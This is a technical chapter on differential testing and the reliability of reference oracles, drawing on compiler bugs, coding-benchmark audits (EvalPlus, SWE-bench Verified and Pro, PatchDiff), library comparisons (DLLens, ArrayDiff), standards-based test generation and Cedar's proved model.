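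The two versions must not share code by accident. If both import a module called `prices`, Python may give both the new copy, and a bug in that copy would then affect both versions. Running the versions in separate processes, each with its own files, avoids this.

Choosing inputs that reach the changed code can be difficult. *DiffTestGen* (Hu, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) uses a language model to choose them for changes to Python libraries. The tool first finds the public functions that lead to the changed code. GPT-5 mini then writes tests, and the tool runs each one on the old and new versions. If the tests miss some changed lines, the tool prompts the model with those lines to generate more tests. It also reruns every test and discards any whose result varies.

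The researchers tried this on 463 changes to libraries such as pandas and SciPy. The tool found a difference in behaviour for 78.2% of them. Each change cost about four cents and took about 16 minutes to check, on average. In a subset of 439 changes, the tool found differences in 350, while an earlier tool found them in 251. Generating nearly five times as many tests with the earlier tool raised its total only to 277, so information about how to reach the changed code helped more than additional tests.

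Most of these differences were intentional, since developers usually change code to make it behave differently. Hu and colleagues looked for regressions by having a language model compare the differences with the developers' description of each change. They did this for the 70 changes where only their tool had found a difference. The model flagged seven, and five of those were real regressions. Developers had already found and fixed two of the five. The researchers checked only the flagged changes by hand, so the model may have missed other regressions.

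A developer can do something similar before upgrading a library. She can install the old and new versions in separate environments, run her program's calls in both and compare the results. Any difference may mean that an assistant's claim about the old version doesn't hold for the new one.

### Bugs in established compilers

A tester who compares a new compiler with an established one usually assumes that the established one is right. That is reasonable for most programs, but established compilers still contain many bugs. *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit* (Lebar, 2026) describes using AI agents to look for bugs in LLVM, which many compilers depend on, including the Rust compiler that Ladybird and Bun now need.

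Lebar began with a fuzzer that Codex had written. It generated random programs, compiled them and checked whether the compiled versions behaved the same as the originals. In three days, it found 40 programs that NVIDIA's compiler for its graphics chips translated wrongly, though some of these errors probably had the same cause. A fuzzer for AMD's compiler, which uses LLVM, found bugs at about the same rate.

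When the fuzzers slowed down, Lebar had Claude agents, 50 at a time, read LLVM's code. They reported hundreds of plausible bugs in one afternoon, which cost more than $10,000. For the part of LLVM that produces code for x86 processors, they reported almost two per minute. These reports were less reliable than the fuzzers' because they depended on the agents' judgement, which was sometimes wrong. The bugs were also less serious on average. Lebar had checked only about 30 of them when he published his results.

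One of those 30 was very serious. Programs use atomic stores to write a value in a single step, so that no other part of the program can read it half-written. LLVM sometimes split such a store in two. As an analogy, if a program changes 0999 to 1000 two digits at a time, another part of it might read 1099. Lebar thinks the mistake would corrupt data 1% of the time and otherwise do no harm. An ordinary comparison of two compiled programs could easily miss it.

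Bugs in the reference compiler matter more as the new compiler improves. Suppose the new compiler mistranslates 1% of a tester's programs and GCC mistranslates one in 100,000. If their errors don't overlap, the new compiler is at fault in about 99.9% of the differences. If it improves until it also mistranslates one in 100,000, GCC is at fault in half of the differences. McKeeman's team found most of their bugs in the compilers they used as references. To decide which compiler is wrong, a tester can check that the program obeys the rules of C and then compile it with a third compiler, such as Clang.

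## Reference solutions that were wrong in coding benchmarks

Lebar found bugs in a compiler that many people trust, but nobody knows how many remain. Coding benchmarks give a better idea of how often a reference is wrong, because engineers and researchers have checked many of their tasks by hand. The reference in a benchmark is usually one person's solution or the tests that came with it, and scores such as those from SpecBench are only as reliable as that reference.

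A faulty reference can pass wrong code (an acceptance error) or fail correct code (a rejection error). In a benchmark, acceptance errors make a model's score too high, and rejection errors make it too low. A developer checking an assistant's code will miss a bug after an acceptance error and look for a nonexistent one after a rejection error. In the terms of the oracle problem, a reference is unsound if it accepts wrong code and incomplete if it rejects correct code.

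### More inputs for HumanEval

Each of HumanEval's 164 short Python tasks gives the model a function's name, parameters and description. The tasks originally had fewer than ten tests each, on average. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, built EvalPlus to measure how much wrong code passed these tests. It runs the model's function and the reference solution on many new inputs and compares the results.

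EvalPlus generates the inputs for each task in three steps:

1. ChatGPT reads the reference solution and some existing inputs, then writes about 30 new inputs that are meant to be difficult.
2. The tool repeatedly picks an input at random and changes it slightly to make another, up to about 1,000 more. The change depends on the type of data. For example, it adds 1 to a number or subtracts 1 from it, and it removes, repeats or alters an item in a list.
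3. It discards inputs that the function isn't meant to handle. The researchers wrote rules for this, such as "n must be above 0", for 83 of the 164 tasks.

This raised the average number of tests per task from 9.6 to 764.1. One of the tasks asks for the items that two lists share, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's answer was wrong but had passed the original tests. In simplified form, it was:

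```python
def common(a, b):
    shared = sorted(set(a) & set(b))
    return list(set(shared))
```

The last line turns the sorted list back into a set, and Python's sets don't keep their items in sorted order. If the shared items are 2, 3 and 4, the standard version of Python happens to return them in order, so the mistake is invisible. When both lists are [6, 8, 1], the function returns [8, 1, 6] instead of [1, 6, 8].

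With the new tests, the share of tasks that GPT-4 solved fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, and ChatGPT's fell from 73.2% to 63.4%. Phind-CodeLlama, an open model, scored slightly below ChatGPT on the original tests but above it on the new ones. These models are now old, but the weakness was in the original tests.

Most of the added tests were unnecessary, since about 16 tests per task gave almost the same result, with GPT-4 scoring 78.0%. Liu and colleagues chose these tests partly because they had exposed wrong answers from other models. When they instead chose tests only to run the same branches of the reference solution as the full set did, GPT-4 scored 86.0%. Those tests caught only about a fifth of the wrong answers that the full set caught, because a test can run every line of a function without using an input that reveals a mistake.

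### Mistakes in HumanEval's own solutions

EvalPlus takes its expected results from the reference solution. If that solution is wrong on some input, a test with that input rejects correct code. The researchers therefore wrote their own solution for each task and compared it with the reference solution. They found 18 defective reference solutions, affecting 11% of the tasks. Ten had faulty logic, five failed on special cases such as an empty list, and three were too slow.

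One of the faulty solutions checks whether a date is valid. It includes these lines, which are meant to reject impossible days in months that have 30:

```python
if month in [4, 6, 9, 11] and day < 1 or day > 30:
    return False
```

Python applies `and` before `or`, so the condition is true whenever the day is above 30, whatever the month. The function therefore rejects 31 December 1999. Brackets around `day < 1 or day > 30` would correct it.

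None of HumanEval's original tests included a date that revealed this error, so it had gone unnoticed. Adding test inputs makes it more important that the reference is right. If EvalPlus had kept the old solution, a correct function would have failed as soon as the tool generated 31 December.

The 11% is a minimum, because the comparison can't detect errors that the old and new solutions share. The rate is that high even though these are short functions that people wrote specifically as model answers.

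### Tests that reject correct fixes

SWE-bench uses larger tasks from real Python projects. A model receives a user's report of a problem and the project's code from before the developers fixed it. It has to write a patch, a set of changes to the code. The benchmark then uses tests from the developers' fix to check whether the patch is correct. At least one of these tests must fail on the old code and pass after the developers' fix.

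Some SWE-bench tasks were unfair, so OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of them, three per task, and published 500 as a more reliable set in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks from that set. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%).

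| Flaw | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests require a particular way of writing the fix | 49 | The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentions |
| The tests check something the description doesn't ask for | 26 | The developers fixed three problems at once. The description covers one of them, but the tests cover all three |
| Other flaws | 7 | |

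The 59.4% covers only the tasks OpenAI audited, which were those that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. A test that rejects correct code makes a model fail, so these tasks were more likely than the others to have such tests. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the full 500, and the true share is higher if any of the 362 unaudited tasks are flawed. Those tasks probably include few tests that reject correct code, since o3 usually passed them, but they could include many that accept wrong code.

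A model can also pass an unfair test if it saw the developers' solution in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One was a Django task whose tests need a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly require. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django may have added this parameter around version 4.1. Passing such a test is evidence that the model knows the reference solution, but not that it could have solved the problem without it.

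OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. In July 2026, it withdrew that recommendation. The audit in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* began with an automated filter that examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks as possibly broken.

Two separate reviews of the flagged tasks followed. In one, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken, or 27.4% of all 731 tasks. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates overall that about 30% of tasks are broken. This is a share of the whole public set, unlike the 59.4%, and it may be too low because the reviews did not cover the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

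A discrepancy as small as one space can cause a rejection error. In an example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the description specified one space but the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

The agents and the engineers disagreed most about tests that let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers chose this as the most common flaw for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. Such tests are probably harder to find in general, because a wrong patch that passes leaves no failure to investigate.

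### Wrong patches that pass

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, looked for these acceptance errors in SWE-bench Verified. They collected 877 patches that three AI tools had written and that had passed the benchmark's tests.

The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the problem. The researchers also ran the rest of each project's tests and found that 68 of the patches, or 7.8%, had broken something that worked with the developers' patch.

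The project's own tests can also miss mistakes, so the researchers built PatchDiff, which compares each patch with the developers' patch. It looks for functions that the patches affect and the project's tests call directly. It then gives GPT-4o mini both patches and the relevant code, and prompts it to write a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other. To exclude unstable tests, PatchDiff runs each test 20 times with each patch and keeps the test only if it passes every time with one of the patches. It found behavioural differences in 260 of the patches, or 29.6%.

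One of these patches was for SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. In a mode that leaves expressions unevaluated, SymPy wrongly rejected ordinary point coordinates as imaginary. An AI tool called CodeStory fixed this by turning off the check in that mode. The tests passed, but users could now create points with imaginary coordinates, which the library is meant to prevent. When PatchDiff's test attempted to create such a point, the developers' patch correctly raised an error but CodeStory's did not.

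Wang and colleagues also tried two general test generators on 133 of the patches. Neither found any differences, while PatchDiff found them for 56. The comparison somewhat favours PatchDiff, because one generator crashed on most of the patches and the other often couldn't set up the project. But the latter still produced tests for 40 patches without finding a difference, so showing the model both patches and asking for a test that separates them probably helps.

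### When a difference is not an error

A patch can behave differently from the developers' patch and still be correct, so the researchers examined 77 of the 260 differing patches by hand.

| Verdict | Patches | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 22 | Most broke something that had worked, or fixed only part of the problem |
| Correct | 4 | In two cases, the developers had also changed something unrelated. In the other two, PatchDiff's test used invalid input |
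| Undecided | 51 | The description did not say which behaviour was wanted |

One undecided case involved Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Saving a chart in Python's own file format caused an error because one part of the chart, the canvas, could not be saved. CodeStory's patch left the canvas out, so it was missing when a user reloaded the chart. The developers' patch kept the canvas available after loading. The person who reported the problem asked only for the error to stop, so the researchers couldn't tell whether a missing canvas was acceptable.

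If the 77 patches are representative, about 11% of all passing patches were definitely wrong, including some that failed the project's other tests but showed no difference in PatchDiff. By this estimate, the tools' reported success rates were about 6 percentage points too high. If all the undecided patches were also wrong, the share of wrong patches would rise to about 31%. The tools date from early 2025 or before, so the rates may be different for current ones.

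In 21 of the 77 cases, the difference came from something the AI tool had added, such as special treatment for an input of 0, and in only 4 from something it had left out. Faulty additions accounted for 8 of the 22 wrong patches, so changes that the task didn't call for deserve particular attention when reviewing an assistant's patch.

### Tests that pass without a fix

SWE-bench at least requires a test that fails on the old code, but developers often fix a bug without adding one. In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and two smaller models redo 212 small changes that people had made to eight C projects, with one attempt at each change. The researchers ran the projects' tests where they could, and two PhD students then inspected every change by hand.

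GPT-4o's changes passed in 124 of the 143 cases in which the tests could run (87%), but the students judged only 69 of all 212 changes correct (33%). These percentages cover different sets of changes, so the gap between them doesn't show how many passing changes were wrong. Each project's results do give a minimum. In FFmpeg, which processes audio and video, all 56 tested changes passed, but the students judged only 10 of the project's 75 changes correct, so at least 46 of the 56 were wrong. The same subtraction for every project shows that at least 56% of the 124 passing changes were wrong.

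If no test covers the bug, the old code passes the project's tests, and so does a patch that changes nothing. GPT-4o returned the code unchanged for 8 of the FFmpeg tasks. A developer can check for a missing test by running the project's tests on the old code first.

The models are old or small, and many current assistants would run the code and try again. That could raise the share of correct changes, but it wouldn't make up for a missing test.

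The human version was not always right either. One task was to write a function that counts the entries in a JSON object and, according to its description, returns 0 if the input isn't an object. The human version returns −1 instead, and because its return type can't hold negative numbers, the caller would receive 4,294,967,295 on most computers. All three models wrote code to return 0, as the description required, though it failed to compile for other reasons. A test that used the human version as the reference would have rejected the correct answer.

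### How the two errors affect a score

Suppose a benchmark's reference rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 20% of wrong ones. The table shows the results for two models that each give 1,000 answers.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 700 | 950 |
| Correct answers that the reference rejects | 70 | 95 |
| Wrong answers that the reference accepts | 60 | 10 |
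| Reported score | 69.0% | 86.5% |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 8.7% | 1.2% |
| Share of rejected answers that are correct | 22.6% | 70.4% |

The weaker model's score is close to its true success rate of 70% because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out, but comparison with the reference gave the wrong verdict on 130 of the model's answers. An accurate overall score therefore doesn't mean that a developer can trust the verdict on a particular program.

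Most of the stronger model's failures are caused by errors in the reference, just as bugs in GCC account for a larger share of the differences as the new compiler improves. This may partly explain why the engineers found flaws in so many of the tasks that o3 failed.

The example treats each answer separately, but in a real benchmark the flaws are in particular tasks. A test that requires two spaces will reject every answer with one space, so rerunning the benchmark and averaging the scores doesn't remove the error.

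### Running new code beside the original function

Many functions in public projects have no good tests. *Synthesizing Executable Specifications to Improve AI Programming Agents* (Jain, 2026) describes R2E, a system that creates tests by using the project's own function as the reference. A model must then write the function again from its description, and R2E compares the two versions.

The system finds the other functions and shared variables that the original function depends on. It gives these to GPT-4 Turbo, which writes a harness, a program that prepares everything the function needs and then tests it. GPT-4 Turbo chooses the inputs but doesn't have to predict the results, because the original function supplies them.

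For example, a function called `indexer` lists the radio signal recordings in a set of folders. The harness creates temporary folders, puts small recordings in them and runs both versions. In simplified form, the comparison is:

```python
def check_indexer(folder):
    new = indexer(folder)
    old = ref_indexer(folder)
    assert len(new) == len(old)
    for a, b in zip(new, old):
        assert a[1].num_bytes == b[1].num_bytes
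```

Here `ref_indexer` is the original function. Before using a harness, R2E runs it with the original function as both the reference and the code being tested. Any failure must then come from the harness or its environment, so R2E discards harnesses that fail. Only about half passed this check, but those that did covered about 95% of the original function's branches.

A quarter of the errors in the discarded harnesses were failed comparisons, even though both sides ran the same code. By default, Python treats two separately created objects as different even if their contents are identical, so the harness has to compare those contents. Whoever writes the harness must also choose which contents to compare. The simplified check above compares only the size of each recording, so it would accept a version that returned the wrong file names.

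After further checks by hand, Jain and his colleagues kept 246 tasks from 137 projects. They checked an AI translation of Google's compression library Zopfli from C to Rust the same way, running both versions on a million inputs.

As with a port, a bug in the original can be mistaken for a requirement. If the original `indexer` skipped the last folder, the harness would reject a new version that included it. R2E also has a model rewrite each function's description, using examples of what the original returned. This makes the task clearer and should prevent some rejection errors, but the new description may include the buggy behaviour.

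Jain acknowledges that running most of a function's branches is a fairly weak check, which fits EvalPlus's results. He suggests mutation testing: making small deliberate mistakes in the original, such as changing a `<` to `<=`, and seeing whether the harness detects them. If the harness misses them, it needs better inputs or a closer comparison of the results.

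## Rival libraries, written standards and proved models as references

R2E can treat a project's original function as correct because the new version is meant to behave the same way. But when rival neural-network libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch give different results for the same calculation, neither is right by default. A tester has to work out which one is wrong, or whether both results are acceptable. A written standard may settle the question, or a simplified model of the program whose properties have been proved.

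### Building an equivalent from another library

TensorFlow's `is_non_decreasing` checks that the numbers in a list never go down. It wrongly returned true for the list 10, 9 when the numbers were stored as unsigned 32-bit integers, which can't be negative. The function subtracted each number from the next and checked that no result was below zero. 9 − 10 probably wrapped around to 4,294,967,295, which passed the check.

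Earlier testing tools looked for a reference inside TensorFlow, such as the same function run on a different kind of chip or called under another name. These references ran much of the same code and also returned true, so the comparison couldn't reveal the shared error.

PyTorch has no function for this task, but a programmer can build one from functions it does have. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Differential Testing With LLMs For Testing Deep Learning Libraries*, describe DLLens, a tool that has a language model do this. The model wrote:

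```python
def pytorch_call(x):
    return torch.all(torch.eq(x, torch.sort(x)[0]))
```

This sorts the list and checks whether sorting changed it. It returns false for the list [10, 9]. TensorFlow's developers fixed their function after the researchers reported the difference.

DLLens works in four steps:

1. GPT-4o mini writes three example calls to the function. The tool varies them, for instance by changing the data type or the number of dimensions, and keeps the inputs that the function accepts.
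2. The model receives the function's name, its parameters and some of these inputs, and writes an equivalent using the other library.
3. DLLens runs both versions on all the inputs. If the equivalent crashes or its result differs by more than 0.1, the model sees what went wrong and revises it, up to five times.
4. Once the two agree on every input, DLLens generates new inputs that should reach different parts of their code, and reports any differences.

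The tool found equivalents for 1,401 of 2,983 functions, at a cost of about $20. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these equivalents by hand. They judged 81 fully equivalent, while the other 19 matched only for some inputs. One of the 19 was meant to match a TensorFlow function that counts how often each whole number appears in a list, up to a limit the user sets. The equivalent ignored the limit and counted every number. None of the inputs in step 3 had a limit low enough to exclude a number in the list, so the mistake went unnoticed.

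Step 3 assumes the library is right. If one of the inputs used in this step triggers a bug in the library, DLLens will reject a correct equivalent, and the model may revise it until it reproduces the bug. The method can therefore find only bugs that those inputs don't trigger.

Li and colleagues reported 71 bugs in the two libraries. Developers confirmed 59, including 46 that nobody had reported before, and rejected 12. Comparing results exposed 40 of the confirmed bugs, and the other 19 were crashes. In one rejected report, TensorFlow returned "not a number" for an infinite complex input where PyTorch returned 1. TensorFlow's developers said "not a number" was the expected result.

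In a separate trial on 200 functions, comparison found 12 bugs but raised 46 false alarms. Equivalents that matched only for some inputs caused 24 of these, special values such as infinity caused 14, and differences in numerical precision caused 8. Ruling out the false alarms took a little over three hours, or about 17 minutes for each bug found.

The researchers also tried building equivalents of TensorFlow functions from NumPy. For 630 functions, DLLens found both a NumPy and a PyTorch equivalent. A tester could run all three versions and see which one differs from the other two. However, the same model wrote both equivalents, so they may share an error.

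### Choosing a numerical tolerance

DLLens accepts results up to 0.1 apart because two correct libraries can round differently. Whether 0.1 is reasonable depends on the size of the numbers. If the correct result is a probability of 0.02 and a bug turns it into 0.09, the difference is 0.07, so the comparison passes.

A tolerance of 0.001 would catch this bug but cause false alarms for large numbers. In the 32-bit format that neural networks often use, neighbouring values near one million are 0.0625 apart. Two correct libraries could return 1,000,000 and 1,000,000.0625, and the comparison would fail.

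Zhou and He (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Input-Requirement-Aware Differential Testing of Array Programming Frameworks*, use a rule that lets the tolerance grow with the numbers. It accepts two results a and b if:

|a − b| < max(1, |b|) × 10⁻⁷

Near one million, this allows a difference of 0.1. Below 1, the tolerance stays at 10⁻⁷, so even this rule can hide a bug if the values are small enough.

| First result | Second result | Cause of the difference | Tolerance 0.1 | Tolerance 0.001 | Scaled tolerance |
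|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.09 | Bug | Pass (wrong) | Fail | Fail |
| 1,000,000.0625 | 1,000,000 | Rounding | Pass | Fail (wrong) | Pass |
| 0.00000002 | 0.00000009 | Bug | Pass (wrong) | Pass (wrong) | Pass (wrong) |

The bug in the last row matters if the program later divides by the result, because the answer will be 4.5 times too small.

A harmless rounding difference can also grow into a large one. Zhou and He describe a case in which one library returns 0 and the other returns 10⁻⁸. The two results are well within the tolerance, but the next function in the test, `sign`, returns 0 for zero and 1 for any positive number. The test then reports a difference of 1, although `sign` works correctly in both libraries. A tester can avoid such false alarms by giving both versions of `sign` the same input.

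### Differences between NumPy and CuPy

CuPy offers most of NumPy's functions but runs them on NVIDIA's graphics chips. An assistant might tell a developer that she can speed up her program by importing CuPy instead of NumPy and changing nothing else, which amounts to claiming that hundreds of functions behave the same in both libraries.

Zhou and He's tool, ArrayDiff, can test it by writing short programs in which one function's result becomes the next function's input, running them with both libraries and comparing the values. It also compared different versions of NumPy, NumPy on two types of processor, and two versions of Octave, a separate language for numerical work.

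Chaining functions exposed bugs that testing each function separately would miss. One was in NumPy 2.1.0:

```python
a = np.flipud(np.array([1, 2]))       # a is [2, 1]
result = np.empty((), dtype="int64")
np.min(a, out=result)                 # stores 2 instead of 1
```

The error occurred only if `flipud` had reversed the list and the program had `min` store its answer in an existing variable. The ghostwriter, the Hypothesis tool that drafts tests, could not have found this error because it doesn't pass one function's result to another and it leaves optional parameters such as `out` at their defaults. The tests it drafted also checked only the shape and data type of a result. They found one difference between the two NumPy versions, compared with seven for the best versions of ArrayDiff.

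ArrayDiff found 47 differences on valid inputs and 39 on invalid ones. Only 23 of the 86 had been confirmed as bugs or documentation problems when Zhou and He published. The next table covers the 37 valid-input differences that had a verdict, including a few that only a rival tool had found, and leaves out another 13 that had no verdict yet.

| Library | Bugs | Intentional changes | False alarms |
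|---|---|---|---|
| CuPy | 15 | 0 | 8 |
| NumPy | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Octave | 0 | 3 | 1 |

Half of the false alarms were numerical errors. Another false alarm involved a program that stores 2 and then 3 in the same element of a list. NumPy keeps the 3, but CuPy leaves the result undefined so that it can run faster. Neither library has a bug, but the assistant's claim is still false, and the developer's program could give wrong answers after the switch to CuPy.

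The 39 differences on invalid inputs matter for the same reason. A maintainer may not care that one library raises an error and the other returns a meaningless number, but a developer whose program relies on the error to detect bad data needs to know before switching libraries.

Zhou and He didn't compare NumPy with Octave, because the two handle memory differently by design. In NumPy, a reversed array made with `flipud` shares its memory with the original. If `a` is [1, 2] and `b` is its reverse, changing the first element of `a` to 9 also changes `b` from [2, 1] to [2, 9]. In Octave, `b` stays [2, 1]. This difference would affect so many programs that real bugs would be hard to find.

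### Checking AI-written GPU code against PyTorch

Tolerance also affects how benchmarks score AI-written code. *KernelBench* (Ouyang et al., 2025) tests whether a model can make PyTorch programs run faster by writing its own kernels, which are small programs for graphics chips. Each of the 250 tasks uses the original PyTorch program as its reference.

In its original form, KernelBench ran both versions on five sets of random numbers and accepted a result a if it was close enough to PyTorch's result b:

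|a − b| ≤ 0.01 + 0.01 × |b|

If PyTorch returns 1, a kernel's result passes if it is between 0.98 and 1.02. Some leeway is necessary because a fast kernel may add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. But if every correct result in a task is within 0.01 of zero, a kernel that returns only zeros will also pass.

Five tests are also too few to detect rare failures reliably. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, five passes show only that the kernel fails on less than about 45% of such inputs. Each input contains many numbers, so the tests will still catch most mistakes that affect ordinary values. They can't catch a kernel that works only for arrays of one size, because each task uses fixed sizes. Before using a kernel that passes, a developer should test it on other sizes and check whether her tolerance rejects a few wrong kernels.

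### Writing tests from a standard

When programs that are meant to follow the same written standard disagree, a tester can consult the standard. The standard can also suggest what to test. *CornerCase* (Singha, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5 to find the rules in internet standards and write tests at the limits they set. For example, the standard for DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses, limits each part of a name to 63 bytes, so a program should accept a part with 63 bytes and reject one with 64.

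CornerCase gives the model one section of the standard at a time and has it copy out each rule word for word. For each rule, the model is also given any sections the rule refers to, and writes tests that barely obey or barely break it. Asking for tests from the whole standard at once worked much worse. For HTTP, it produced 13 tests on which servers disagreed, compared with 297 for the full method.

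The researchers ran the tests on 38 programs and kept every test on which at least two programs responded differently. GPT-5 scored each remaining test from 0 to 10 for how likely it was to show a real bug. The researchers then grouped the high-scoring tests by rule and examined the best candidate from each group.

| Protocol | Purpose | Rules | Tests | Tests with differing responses | Candidates for human review |
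|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMTP | Sending email | 177 | 630 | 526 | 54 |
| DNS | Looking up names | 65 | 213 | 156 | 23 |
| BGP | Routing between networks | 28 | 98 | 64 | 20 |
| HTTP | Requesting web pages | 239 | 757 | 297 | 42 |
| QUIC | Setting up fast connections | 136 | 328 | 16 | 5 |

Singha and colleagues filed 42 bug reports from the 144 candidates. Maintainers had acknowledged 26 of them and fixed 18 by publication. The other 1,017 differences weren't necessarily false alarms, since many tests can expose the same bug and nobody examined those with low scores.

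In one confirmed case, a test began a second email before finishing the first, which the SMTP standard forbids. Most servers returned an error, but Mailpit accepted the command. The standard made it easy to decide which program was wrong. Other rules use "should" instead of "must", which leaves some freedom. The researchers discarded differences where the standard allowed more than one response.

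CornerCase misses errors that all the tested programs share, though it could catch some of them. It labels each test as barely valid or barely invalid, but discards any test on which all programs respond alike. If every server accepted a 64-byte name, the tool would report nothing, even though it had labelled the name invalid. Checking responses against the labels would reveal such errors, but it would also produce more false alarms when the model misinterprets a rule.

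### Adding code and past bugs

*DIFFSPEC* (Rao, Ramananandro and colleagues, 2024) gives the model the standard, the code of two implementations and a list of common kinds of past bugs. The model describes how the two implementations differ, then writes tests for each combination of a code difference and a kind of bug.

They first tried this on eBPF, a system for running small programs safely inside an operating system's kernel. Tests based only on the standard and existing tests exposed at most 39 differences between three implementations. Adding past bugs raised this to 271, and also adding code differences raised it to 1,901. Part of the increase probably came from writing more tests, but more tests alone aren't enough, since 200,000 randomly generated programs exposed only four differences.

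The researchers checked 200 of the 1,901 by hand and found four bugs, which maintainers confirmed. In one test, a program should have read a zero from memory. Two implementations returned zero, but Linux returned a large number that Rao and colleagues attribute to a leak of kernel memory. In another, all three gave different results, so there was no majority to follow. Many other differences were not bugs. For example, some tests used a value that the program had never set, or called helper functions that are expected to vary between systems.

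For WebAssembly, a format that lets browsers run programs written in many languages, the researchers had a stronger reference. Its standard comes with a reference interpreter, a program that shows how the standard should work. They compared it with three other programs on whether each test was valid WebAssembly:

| Program | Differences from the reference interpreter | Confirmed bugs |
|---|---|---|
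| Wasmtime | 256 | 0 |
| V8, used in Chrome | 37 | 0 |
| Wizard | 6 | 2 |

The program with the fewest differences had both bugs. The larger counts of differences arise partly because the interpreter distinguishes two kinds of invalid program that the others treat alike. A single harmless difference of this kind can affect hundreds of tests. The tool had also been exposed to Wizard's code but not to that of the other two, so its tests may have suited Wizard better.

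### A JavaScript standard with 27 bugs

A reference interpreter makes a standard executable, so testers can also use it to look for mistakes in the standard. Park, An and colleagues did this for JavaScript in *JEST* (2021). The JavaScript standard describes most operations as numbered steps in English. The researchers converted these steps into an interpreter, used it to compute the expected results of 1,700 generated JavaScript programs, and ran those programs on four engines.

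A disagreement between the standard and only one engine suggested a bug in that engine, while a disagreement with most of the engines suggested a bug in the standard. This method found 44 bugs in the engines and 27 in the 2020 edition of the standard.

The majority can be wrong, however. A tester who trusted the engines that wrongly rounded 0.49999999999999994 to 1 would have blamed the standard's rule, which was correct. Counting how many implementations agree helps decide where to look first, but someone still has to read the disputed rule and work through the example.

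### A model with proofs about it

Amazon's Cedar is a language for writing rules about who may do what in an application. One rule might permit all staff to read a document, and another might forbid contractors to read it. A bug in the program that applies these rules could give the wrong people access.

*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen et al., 2024) describes how the team wrote the program's main parts twice. The production version is in Rust and has to be fast. The other is a simpler model in Lean, a language for writing programs with proofs that a computer can check. Among other things, the team proved that the model denies a request unless a rule permits it, and that a matching "forbid" rule always overrides a "permit" rule.

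A Python function written here for illustration shows how simple the central decision can be:

```python
def decide(rules, request):
    matching = [r for r in rules if r.matches(request)]
    if any(r.effect == "forbid" for r in matching):
        return "deny"
    if any(r.effect == "permit" for r in matching):
        return "allow"
    return "deny"
```

Suppose a programmer speeds up the production version by having it stop at the first matching rule. If the rule for staff comes before the rule for contractors, the new version lets a contractor read the document. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it is about the model, not the Rust code.

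Cedar's team therefore uses differential testing, with random rules, data and requests, to check that the two agree. The generator has to produce interesting cases often. If random requests matched each of the two rules 1% of the time, independently, only one in 10,000 would match both, and 1,000 tests would probably miss the bug. Building requests from the names that appear in the rules makes such matches much more likely.

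While writing the proofs, the team found four bugs in Cedar's validator, which checks rules for mistakes before anyone uses them. Differential and property-based testing found another 21 bugs in various parts of Cedar. So the team found most of the bugs by running the production code, even though they had a proved model.

Some parts of Cedar have no model, including the parser, which reads the text of a rule. The team instead checks properties of the parser, such as whether converting a rule to text and back gives the same rule. Proofs about Cedar also cannot show that a company's rules express what the company wants. If someone forgets to forbid contractors, both versions will apply the rules without that restriction.

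The same approach could work for AI-written code. An assistant can write the fast version while a person reads the short model closely. If the assistant also writes the model and its proofs, the proof checker will reject faulty proofs, but a person still has to check that the proofs establish the right property.

### Cost and remaining trust

These references differ in how much work they take and in what can still go wrong:

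| Reference | Main cost | What the tester still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent built from a rival library | Little money, but hours spent on false alarms | The equivalent covers the same inputs, and the tolerance suits the numbers |
| Several programs that follow one standard | Setting up every program and judging the differences | The programs don't all make the same mistake |
| Standard turned into a program | Translating the standard and keeping the translation current | The translation and the standard are both correct |
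| Proved model | Experts to write and maintain the model and its proofs | The properties are the right ones, and the tests reach the cases where the code and the model differ |

To check a claim about one library function, a developer can ask an assistant for an equivalent built from another library. The PyTorch version of `is_non_decreasing` has one line of working code, so she can read all of it before using it as a reference. A proved model makes more sense when many programs depend on the code and one wrong answer could do serious harm, as with code that decides who may read a file.
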